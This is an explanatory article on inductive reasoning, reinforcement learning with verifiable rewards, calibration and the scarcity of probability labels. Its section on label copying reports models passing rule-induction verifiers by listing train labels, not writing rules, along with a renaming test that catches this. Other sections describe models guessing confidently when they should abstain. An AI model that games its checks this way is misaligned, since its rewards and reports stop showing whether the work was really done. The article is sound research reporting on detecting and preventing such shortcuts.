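# Inductive Reasoning, Training on Verifiable Tasks, and the Reliability of Language Models

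## What is inductive reasoning, and what is training on verifiable tasks?

Inductive reasoning is reasoning from evidence that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. A doctor reasons inductively from symptoms to a likely illness, and a forecaster from polls to a likely election winner. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to do the same whenever the known facts don't settle a user's question. But much of their training in reasoning comes from mathematics and programming exercises, because a program can check every answer. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some researchers suspect that it gives models too little practice at induction, which would affect how far people can trust their answers.

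### Deduction, induction and abduction

The usual classification of reasoning comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Until about 1865, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, logicians divided arguments into deductive (necessary) and inductive (probable). Peirce kept the deductive category and divided the probable arguments into induction and abduction.

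Deduction applies a general rule to a case to reach a result. If a café shuts at six on Sundays and today is Sunday, it will shut at six today. Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion would be a contradiction. Induction goes from cases to a general rule. A neighbour who has never seen the opening hours, but has walked past at half past six on five Sundays and found the door locked each time, concludes that the café is always shut by then on Sundays. Next Sunday could refute that conclusion. Abduction goes from an observation to a hidden cause or fact that would explain it. The neighbour finds the café dark at noon on a Tuesday and supposes that the owner is ill.

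Peirce derived induction and abduction by rearranging a deductive syllogism. If all the balls in an urn are red and a handful came from that urn, we can deduce that the handful is red. Swapping the conclusion with the general rule gives an induction (the handful is red and came from the urn, so all the balls in the urn are red). Swapping the conclusion with the claim about where the handful came from gives an abduction (the urn holds only red balls and the handful is red, so the handful came from this urn). Both induction and abduction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and the abduction here is plainly a guess.

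Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, points out that Peirce's writings on abduction never mention the *best* explanation, an idea that recent work treats as crucial. The idea is needed whenever explanations compete. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, give an example: when we hear birdsong, there is probably a bird outside, but someone could be playing a recording through a speaker.

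The older two-way split between deduction and induction is often more convenient for describing the tasks a language model faces. In a deductive task, the answer follows from the information given, so a grader can mark it right or wrong. In an inductive task, the evidence supports several conclusions to different degrees without settling which is true. Abduction counts as inductive in this broad sense.

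Note that probability alone does not make a task inductive. If 70% of the balls in an urn are red, the chance of drawing a red one at random is 70%, and a grader can mark any other answer wrong. (Peirce, too, filed the step from a known percentage in the urn to the same percentage in a sample under deduction, even though the sample may turn out otherwise.)

### Finding rules and forming beliefs

Researchers use different tests for two kinds of inductive task. In rule induction, the model must find the general rule behind a few examples. In belief estimation, it must give a probability or a whole distribution for an unknown quantity.

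*A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) treats induction mainly as rule induction, and one of its puzzles shows how evidence narrows the possible rules. A hidden rule turns the list [5, 9] into [9, 5] and the list [3, 3, 4] into [4, 3, 3]. The rule could be to reverse the list, sort it from high to low, or swap its first and last elements. In a third example, [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] becomes [5, 2, 3, 4, 1], and of these rules only the swap fits. In other puzzles, the examples fit more than one rule. The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if each number doubles, and with 7 if the steps grow by one each time.

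A program can do much of the grading in rule induction, because it can run a proposed rule on the examples, and whoever wrote the puzzle knows which rule produced them. Sun and Saparov use this in their benchmark of invented worlds, where they hide some of the facts and ask a model to propose the missing ones. An answer is weakly correct if it explains all the observations, and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts exactly.

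Belief estimation has no equally definite check, so an evaluator has to compare the model's distribution with one computed another way, or collect many predictions and count how often they come true. A model could be good at finding rules and bad at estimating probabilities, or the reverse, so a result about one skill is weak evidence about the other.

### One tennis player, two questions

A new member of a tennis club has won three matches and lost one. How likely is this player to win a match at the club?

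We assume that the unknown chance, *p*, is the same in every match and that the matches do not influence one another. We start with a prior, a probability distribution over *p* that represents what the reasoner believed before seeing any results. Under a uniform prior, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Three wins and a loss have probability proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this quantity and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior, the distribution over *p* after seeing the results.

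Here the posterior is a standard curve called Beta(4, 2), where the two numbers are the wins plus one and the losses plus one. Its mean is 4/6, or 0.67, and its standard deviation is 0.18. The spread is wide, with 90% of the probability between about 0.34 and 0.92, and a 19% chance that the player loses more often than not. If the record had been thirty wins and ten losses, the same ratio, the mean would be 0.74 and the standard deviation 0.07.

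We can also ask a deductive question about the same player: if the club gives three points for a win and one for a loss, how many points does the player have? The answer is ten, and a one-line program can detect that any other answer is wrong.

No such program exists for the question about *p*. A reasoner who believes that the club's members are closely matched might start from Beta(10, 10), a prior concentrated around one half, and get a mean of 0.54 from the same four matches. Both reasoners have done the arithmetic correctly. The next match won't show which of them is right, since a win is compatible with both beliefs.

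Once someone has fixed the prior and the assumptions about the matches, calculating 0.67 from them is a deductive task. The original question is inductive because it supplies neither, so the reasoner has to rely on a sensible understanding of tennis clubs. A model that can do every exercise in a statistics textbook might still have a poor one.

### How training with verifiable rewards works

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Developers then refine it in a stage called post-training, to which RLVR belongs. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models. One round goes like this:

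1. The trainer gives the model a prompt, a task that comes with some way of checking the answer. The question about the player's points would do.
2. The model writes several answers, usually with a chain of reasoning before the final result. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it has learned.
3. A program called the verifier extracts each final result and compares it with the stored one. For code, it runs the submission against a set of tests.
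4. The check sets the reward. *Tulu 3* gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else; other developers use 1 and 0, or 1 and −1.
5. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the rewarded answers become likelier and the others less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

Models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering are called reasoning models, and most of them have been through many rounds of this training. The verifier replaces the reward model, a second neural network that older methods train to predict which answers people will prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the main advantage, because there is no flawed network for the model to exploit. An incorrect answer can still pass the check, as when a faulty program passes weak tests.

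The original run was small. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average over all benchmarks barely moved, from 64.4 to 64.8. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it slipped from 56.1 to 55.0. The gains fell mostly where the practice had been. (It would be rash to read much about today's far longer runs into this, but it is the pattern that someone worried about induction would expect.)

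A common algorithm for the update step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs another network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO saves that expense by comparing the answers to one prompt with each other. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question. Each answer receives an advantage:

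advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a reward model. In RLVR they come from the verifier, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the formula with a reward of 1 for a match with the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model answers a hard question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to those numbers. With six correct answers out of eight the figures turn around, to +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.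 (Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.)

Mathematics and code suit this procedure because they are domains "where objective truths exist" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*), and a program can easily establish those truths by comparing results or running tests. By November 2026, machine checking had been applied to a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies the proof, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge made it with the model Claude.

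But some verifiable tasks are not deductive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists factual questions, which a program can check against a database, and games, which end in a win or a loss. A puzzle-setter who knows the hidden rule can also check an answer to a rule-induction task. So the worry about induction is more about which tasks developers usually use in RLVR, and what a right-or-wrong mark can convey, than about any strict limit on which tasks the method accepts.

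### Calibration, scoring and abstention

The quality of a model's beliefs is distinct from how many questions it answers correctly, and describing how to measure that quality requires a few more terms.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims are true. If it assigns a probability of 70% to each of a thousand claims, about 700 of them are true.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the rate at which its predictions come true. An evaluator groups predictions by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90%, of which 70 come true, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 come true. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10. Zero is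 a perfect score, but predictions can have a low ECE without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

A proper scoring rule closes that loophole by scoring stated probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. If the tennis player wins two matches in three, stating 0.67 scores 0.22 on average, while stating certainty scores 0.33. Without the squaring, the rule would not be proper, because stating certainty would still score 0.33 on average but stating 0.67 would score 0.44.

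Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the information given is not enough to answer the question. A model that has seen only the four results should abstain if asked whether the tennis player is left-handed.

Reliability is the broadest of these terms. It covers how far people can trust a model's answers, stated confidence and actions, including when the model lacks the answer. High accuracy helps, but if a model is right 90% of the time and states the same confidence in every answer, users cannot tell from its stated confidence which answers are wrong.

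### The hypothesis and its parts

In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and two colleagues at Princeton University (2026) observe that post-training for reasoning typically concentrates on deductive tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can verify the answer. Many real problems are inductive, which means that "agents must infer uncertain beliefs from sparse, ambiguous observations". The researchers' test problems resemble the tennis example, with a few match results followed by questions about a player's strength or the winner of a coming match. They say that models do well at deduction but are still not good enough at induction. To address this, they propose program-based posterior training, which runs probabilistic programs to compute the posteriors that a model should learn to match.

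This is really several claims, and they need not stand or fall together:

1. The reward misses something. Zhang and colleagues contrast the single verifiable answer, around which most reasoning training revolves, with the need in induction to keep several possibilities open. Sun and Saparov likewise think it difficult to define a verifiable reward for ambiguous problems (although their own benchmark scores answers automatically, which suggests that the difficulty is less severe for rules than for beliefs).
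2. Labels are scarce. A label is the target that a training example holds up to the model, and for an uncertain belief it ought to be a soft label, a probability distribution instead of a single answer. Human judgements are expensive to collect, labels from a stronger model can inherit that model's errors, and real situations seldom come with a known posterior.
3. Models are weak at induction, or at least weaker than their record in mathematics would lead anyone to expect.
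4. The training is the cause. On this claim the weakness exists because RLVR rewarded other things, and a different diet of tasks would have prevented it.
5. Reliability suffers. Poor induction shows up in practice as misplaced confidence, as answers where the model should have abstained, or as bad advice.

Zhang and colleagues argue directly that labels are scarce, and they measure how far models' estimates are from computed posteriors. The claim that RLVR made models worse at induction is more in the background of their paper. They show that new training data improves two small models, but this doesn't establish that RLVR caused the weakness. Models might have been poor at estimating odds before anyone rewarded them for solving equations, in which case RLVR merely failed to help. Or practice at mathematics might improve induction, leaving models still weak but less so than before. To distinguish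 these possibilities, researchers would need to compare the same model's performance on inductive tasks before and after RLVR.

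## What does a right-or-wrong reward leave untaught?

The claim about the reward is the easiest of the five to examine, because much of it is arithmetic. A right-or-wrong reward can fail to teach induction in two unrelated ways. First, the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its answer, so the model can earn it without learning how confident to be. Second, a verifier can accept an answer that contains no induction, so the model can receive the full reward without finding the rule.

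### The same answer at 51% and at 99%

Suppose the evidence in a question leaves two possible answers, A and B, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so A is the stored answer to 70% of such questions. The model earns 1 if its answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. It could always answer A, answer in proportion to its belief (A 70% of the time and B 30%), or abstain. The middle column gives the average reward for each policy. The outer columns give the same averages for a model that is almost evenly split between the answers and for one that is nearly certain.

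| Policy | A has probability 0.51 | A has probability 0.70 | A has probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Answer in proportion to belief | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.58 is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, and abstaining gets no reward because "I don't know" matches no stored answer. Always answering A gets the highest reward in every column, so the best policy is the same at 0.51 as at 0.99, and a model can follow it without distinguishing between the columns.

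This holds for any number of answers. If the model gives answer *i* with probability *qᵢ*, and that answer is correct with probability *pᵢ*, the average reward is the sum of *qᵢpᵢ*. This is a weighted average of the *pᵢ*, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by always giving the answer most likely to be correct, even if that answer has only a 1% chance of being correct. Changing the reward scale doesn't help, because GRPO's advantages are the same for rewards of 10 and 0, 1 and 0, or 1 and −1. Abstaining would do better only if the verifier gave it a separate score.

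Suppose the model answers A a fraction *q* of the time and B otherwise. Answer A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3, so the overall mean is 0.3 + 0.4*q*. A is above that mean by 0.4(1 − *q*), and B is below it by 0.4*q*. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.) Training therefore keeps favouring A until *q* reaches 1, even if the model started out answering in proportion to its beliefs.

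Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. A patient has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. A doctor might suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone, and order a blood count and a urine test to find out which. A model rewarded for naming the one recorded diagnosis does best by always naming the more common illness.

It would be wrong to conclude that RLVR teaches nothing about uncertain questions. To collect the 0.7, the model has to know that A is likelier than B, and working that out from evidence is real inductive work. What goes untaught is the 0.7. The reward doesn't punish the model for holding that belief, or for writing it somewhere in its chain of reasoning, since the verifier checks only the final result. So the arithmetic predicts that RLVR will neglect the strength of beliefs. Whether long practice at committing to one answer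 also makes those beliefs worse is something only experiments can settle. (Developers can change the arithmetic by scoring a stated confidence, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), or by rewarding a list of several answers, as Puri and colleagues do.)

### Why guessing beats abstaining

Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a blank or a wrong answer. A student who doesn't know the answer should guess. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

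Under a right-or-wrong reward, "I don't know" always scores zero. There are finitely many possible answers and at least one is correct, so at least one has a positive probability of being correct, and giving that answer scores more than zero on average. The best guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be correct and whatever the model's beliefs about which answer the grader will accept. If Model A always says "I don't know" when it is unsure, and Model B is identical except that it guesses in those cases, Model B gets the higher score on every test of this kind, although most people would rather rely on Model A.

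Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

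The same scoring also discourages methods that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple one on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers twice, independently, and abstains if the two answers conflict. This reduced errors for all four, but it also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When each error subtracted a point, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

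Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is above the threshold *t*. With *t* at 0.5, an error loses 1 point, and our model, whose probability of being right is 0.7, has an expected score of 0.4 from answering A. With *t* at 0.75, an error loses 3 points, the expected score is −0.2, and the model should abstain. The difference between 0.7 and 0.99 now affects what the model should do, though the difference between 0.8 and 0.99 still doesn't unless other questions set a higher threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely specify a threshold when they ask a chatbot something.

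This argument about tests also extends to training. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by benchmark scores, so the scores shape models indirectly. RLVR makes the connection more direct, because its reward usually has the same form as the score. Puri and colleagues accordingly list the incentive to guess as a key limitation of RLVR.

But RLVR can't be the only source of the problem. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays people ask it for. On this account, right-or-wrong grading explains why later training fails to remove hallucination. The incentive to guess also doesn't fully determine how a model behaves,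 since GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model and abstains a good deal.

### When several answers are acceptable

The examples so far had only one correct answer, but many inductive questions have several good answers, as when more than one hypothesis fits all the evidence. A model then loses no reward by spreading its answers over the good ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a model that always repeats one valid answer gets exactly the same average reward as a model that produces every valid answer, so the reward alone gives no reason to prefer either.

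In practice, models tend to drift towards repeating the same solution. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests this directly. One of its problems asks for a colouring of a graph and has six valid answers. The paper reports that as training made the model more accurate, its correct outputs concentrated on a single one of the six. The loss of variety appeared at three model sizes and with two versions of GRPO.

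Sampling explains part of this. An answer can earn a reward only when the model produces it, so of two equally good answers, the likelier one is reinforced more often. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the formula for a simple case in which each prompt has its own parameters. If two rewarded answers have probabilities π₁ and π₂, and the model's overall pass rate on the prompt is *V*, then log(π₁/π₂) grows at a rate proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − *V*). If the probabilities start at 0.3 and 0.2, the gap keeps widening until the model passes nearly every time.

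The penalty for drifting away from the starting model ought to prevent this. In theory, with a small penalty, the best policy is what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with the invalid answers removed and the proportions among the valid ones unchanged. A real network may not be able to represent the filtered model exactly, and then it has to trade validity against variety. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. The filtered model gives the valid ones probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One approximation stays close to these proportions but leaves 7% of its probability on invalid outputs. Another leaves only 2% there but puts 88% on a single valid output. The second scores higher if the penalty's weight is below about 0.06. Some researchers advocate dropping the penalty altogether.

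This matters for induction because disagreement between a model's answers is a clue to its uncertainty. The repair that Kalai and colleagues tried depends on that clue. If our model answers A and B in proportion to its beliefs, two independent answers will conflict 42% of the time, and the user can learn from the conflict that the model is uncertain. Once training has pushed the model to say A every time, the two answers always agree, whether the model's probability for A is 0.51 or 0.99.

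The evidence is mixed. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles for which a program can list every valid hypothesis. In one, the model sees stacked blocks from above and has to propose arrangements that match the view. Models mostly proposed valid hypotheses, but as the number of valid ones grew, they kept repeating a few. Yet reasoning models generally found more of the possibilities than other models. So RLVR may leave a model with a narrower range of answers than it had before, but a wider range than models that can't reason well enough to find the alternatives.

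### Labels in place of a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that models can pass a check on rule induction without proposing a rule. Rule induction looks safer for RLVR because of this check, in which a program runs the proposed rule on the examples.

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule, in a logic language a computer can run, that picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. In the smallest version, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

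Some models answered, in effect, "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound". This copies the labels from the question and can't classify a third train, although the instructions explicitly ask for a rule that captures the pattern. Every label is correct, so a verifier that runs the answer on the listed trains accepts it. Such a verifier is a natural choice because the same rule can be written in many ways, and comparing an answer's text with a stored rule would reject good answers.

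Helff and colleagues detect the trick by running the model's answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which train0 has become t1, car0 has become c1, and so on, while the colours and other attributes stay the same. The rule "Eastbound if it has a red car" still works on the copy, but "Train0 is eastbound" fails because there is no longer a train0. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

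Some shortcuts were less obvious than a list. GPT-5 once wrote its answer in the form of a rule, saying that a train was eastbound if it had car0_1, or another named car, and so on. A person skimming the output could easily mistake that for an honest attempt.

The table gives results for some of the models. The hard puzzles are the 250 most complex, and a model counts as solving one only if its answer is still correct after the renaming.

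| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Hard puzzles solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | Presumably | 44% | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | Presumably | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
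| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 1% | 0 |

The eight models without RLVR produced no shortcuts, though OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so whether its models used RLVR is presumed. The other models produced 40 shortcuts on the easier puzzles (complexity levels 1 to 10) and 458 on the harder ones (levels 11 to 20). Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o failed nearly all the hard puzzles and never copied labels.

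The number of shortcuts GPT-5-mini produced rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation may go into finding ways around the verifier. The extra effort also produced more real rules, raising the share of hard puzzles the model solved from 8% to 44%.

One small model, GPT-5-nano, accounts for nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts. GPT-5 has four, and two OLMo-3 models known to have gone through RLVR have none. OLMo-3.1, which had a longer run of RLVR in the same set-up, has thirteen. That fits the idea that shortcuts become more common with more RLVR, but thirteen cases in a thousand is weak evidence. Commercial models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so comparing them can't show what caused the shortcuts.

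Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. The ordinary verifier rewarded answers that passed on the original puzzle, and the renaming verifier rewarded answers that passed on the renamed one. The researchers tracked scores on both versions of the puzzles in each run, with a maximum reward of 10. With the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept climbing while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

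This is good evidence that a weak verifier can teach a model to copy labels, and that a stricter one can prevent it. It doesn't show that GPT-5-mini learned to copy labels this way, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which verifiers were used to train it. All the evidence also comes from one benchmark with one kind of puzzle. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens in mathematical, causal or abductive reasoning, or when larger models are trained.

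### When training rewards an accepted error

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, treat the train experiment as a case of a general problem and work out some of the theory. Call an answer an accepted error if it passes the verifier but fails the real task. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that pass, and *q* the share of passing answers that are accepted errors. RLVR raises *p*, but the share of all answers that are really correct is *p*(1 − *q*), which can fall while *p* rises. If *p* goes from 0.6 to 0.9 while *q* goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of correct answers drops from 0.30 to 0.18. Accepted errors can also reinforce themselves, because the larger their share of the rewarded answers, the more they contribute to the next update.

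To see how bad this can get, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows that a model can earn almost the full reward while getting almost every answer wrong. The figures don't indicate what to expect in ordinary training, because the hint makes this an extreme case and the researchers had first taught the model to sometimes give wrong answers that the verifier would accept.

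A second result is that a program working only from the training record cannot tell whether all the accepted answers are correct or many are wrong. If two worlds differed only in this respect and had the same verifier, the prompts, answers, rewards and updates would be identical in both. A person can tell the difference by reading the answers, but only because they already know what counts as a rule. The developer therefore has to add information about correctness. In the digit task, checking a quarter of the accepted answers and correcting the updates accordingly raised correctness to 95.2%. The renaming test supplies the same sort of information without human labour.

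Researchers disagree about how much training usually amplifies accepted errors. Li and colleagues review studies on both sides. In some, a verifier with up to 20% noise did almost no harm, or the trained model's wrong programs were ones that the starting model already wrote. In others, including the train experiment, the errors grew. Li and colleagues propose that the answer depends on how many prompts accept the same mistake. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a mistake that pays on one prompt and fails on the rest gets pushed down, while one that pays nearly everywhere can get pushed up. They tested this on 64 multiplication problems with a tiny network. In the starting models, about 13% of rewarded answers were errors. Training cut that to 2.5% when each error paid on only one problem. When the same error paid on all of them it ended at 16%, though with so much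 variation between runs that the rise could be chance. (The rise was clearer with other training settings.)

If this explanation carries over to larger models, copying labels is close to the worst case. The exact text differs between puzzles, but the method is always the same, and a verifier that checks only the listed trains accepts it every time.

Renaming doesn't catch every answer that lacks a general rule, either. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) studied similar puzzles, in which a model must write one logical formula that picks out the right objects in several small worlds. Models often produced bloated formulas that handled each world as a separate case. For trains, such an answer might be "eastbound if it has a red car and a long car, or two blue cars and no roof, or...", with a clause for each train in the question. It contains no names, so it would survive any renaming. Testing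 it on a fresh set of trains would expose it, and Batzoglou tests the final formulas on worlds that the model hasn't seen. Whoever sets the puzzle can always generate more examples from the hidden rule, so a developer could build this check into the reward as well.

### What a perfect verifier would still leave out

Even if a developer did all of this, and the verifier accepted only the rule the puzzle-setter had in mind, a lucky guess would earn the same reward as a well-founded conclusion. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4 again, and suppose the stored answer is 8. A model that answers 8 without considering the other possibility, 7, earns the full reward. So does one that rates the two about equally likely and picks 8. A model that answers "8 or 7, and I can't tell which" earns nothing, although its answer reflects the evidence best.

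The same was true in the train experiment. The renaming verifier stopped the copying by changing which answers counted as correct. But a rule that passed earned the same reward whether the model had given it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, so neither run rewarded the model for learning the difference.

A stricter check of this kind doesn't help with belief estimation, because renaming the tennis players won't show whether 0.67 or 0.54 is the better estimate of the new member's chances.

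## Why are labels for uncertain beliefs hard to obtain?

To teach a model to believe A with probability 0.7, rather than just answer A, a developer needs training examples labeled with that probability. These labels are hard to obtain because competent people can disagree about which probability distribution should be the label for an inductive question, whereas a mathematics problem has the same answer no matter who solves it.

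### One record, several labels

The tennis player with three wins and a loss has a 0.67 chance of winning under a uniform prior, and 0.54 under a prior that treats the club's members as closely matched. The estimate also depends on how we heard about the results. If the player reported them, and mentions every win but only half of the losses, the same record is weaker evidence of skill, and the estimate under the uniform prior falls to about 0.58. Someone who takes the record as complete and someone who suspects boasting would write different labels for the same text, even if both calculate correctly.

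More evidence shrinks the disagreement caused by different priors. After 300 wins and 100 losses, the two priors lead to estimates of 0.75 and 0.74. But more evidence doesn't resolve the disagreement over whether the player is boasting. If the player reports 300 wins and 100 losses, the trusting reader still estimates 0.75 and the suspicious one about 0.60.

This doesn't make every label as good as every other. An estimate of 0.05 would be hard to defend on any of these assumptions, so imperfect labels could still steer a model away from bad beliefs. Developers have four main places to look for them:

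| Source of the label | Cost | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | Ten or more people per question | Noise, and biases that people share |
| Prediction-market prices | Low where a market exists | Most questions have no market |
| A stronger model | Low | The trained model inherits its errors |
| Real outcomes | Low, but often after a long wait | One draw per question, which the model may already know |

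(A developer can also compute a posterior from an explicit model of the situation, which states the assumptions openly but doesn't make them true.)

### Asking people

Kohli (2026) measured how many people's judgements are needed to make a label in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. For each pair of sentences in the main dataset, ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Their judgements on a typical pair might split 62, 13 and 25. Kohli trained a small language model on labels built from some of the 100 judgements, and compared it with one trained on the majority's answer alone.

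With labels from three people per item, the model got 81% of the improvement in matching the human distribution that labels from all 100 people would have given. With ten, it got 91%. Learning *which* items divide people was harder: three people gave only 51% of that improvement, ten gave 74% and twenty gave 89%. This skill is more relevant to induction, because a model should be unsure only when the answer is uncertain. Lowering the probability of every majority answer by the same amount, which needs no extra judgements, left the model no better at telling ambiguous items from clear ones. At twenty people per item, a training set the size of *Tulu 3*'s 30,000 prompts would take 600,000 judgements.

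Even a perfect count of votes can be the wrong label, because it measures how many people chose each answer, not how likely the answer is. If 100 club members all give the newcomer a 0.67 chance of winning, and each has to name the more likely result, all 100 will name a win, so the label will be 1.0 instead of 0.67.

Asking people for probabilities avoids this problem, but *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) notes that annotators often find it hard to assign them accurately. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) measured the errors in a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The study divided their errors into bias (leaning consistently one way),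 noise (random variation unrelated to what happens) and missing information, and estimated that eliminating noise would cut the Brier score by about half and eliminating bias would cut it by about a quarter.

Most groups put too much probability on change. On one set of 140 questions, the status quo changed about a fifth of the time, so someone who always gave change a 20% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.16. Untrained individuals averaged 0.19, which is worse, though they couldn't have known in advance that 20% was the right number. Teams of "superforecasters", whom the organisers chose from the top 2% of participants, scored 0.08. So some people can supply good labels, but they are scarce.

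People also make errors when the correct posterior can be computed. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) classes 45% of subjects in one such experiment as "noisy Bayesians", whose judgements follow Bayes' rule but with a lot of random error. It classes the rest as "conservatives", who give new evidence too little weight.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averages of forecasts improve accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, also reduce bias and extract more information. If a share that pays a dollar when an event happens trades at 70 cents, the market's probability for that event is about 70%.

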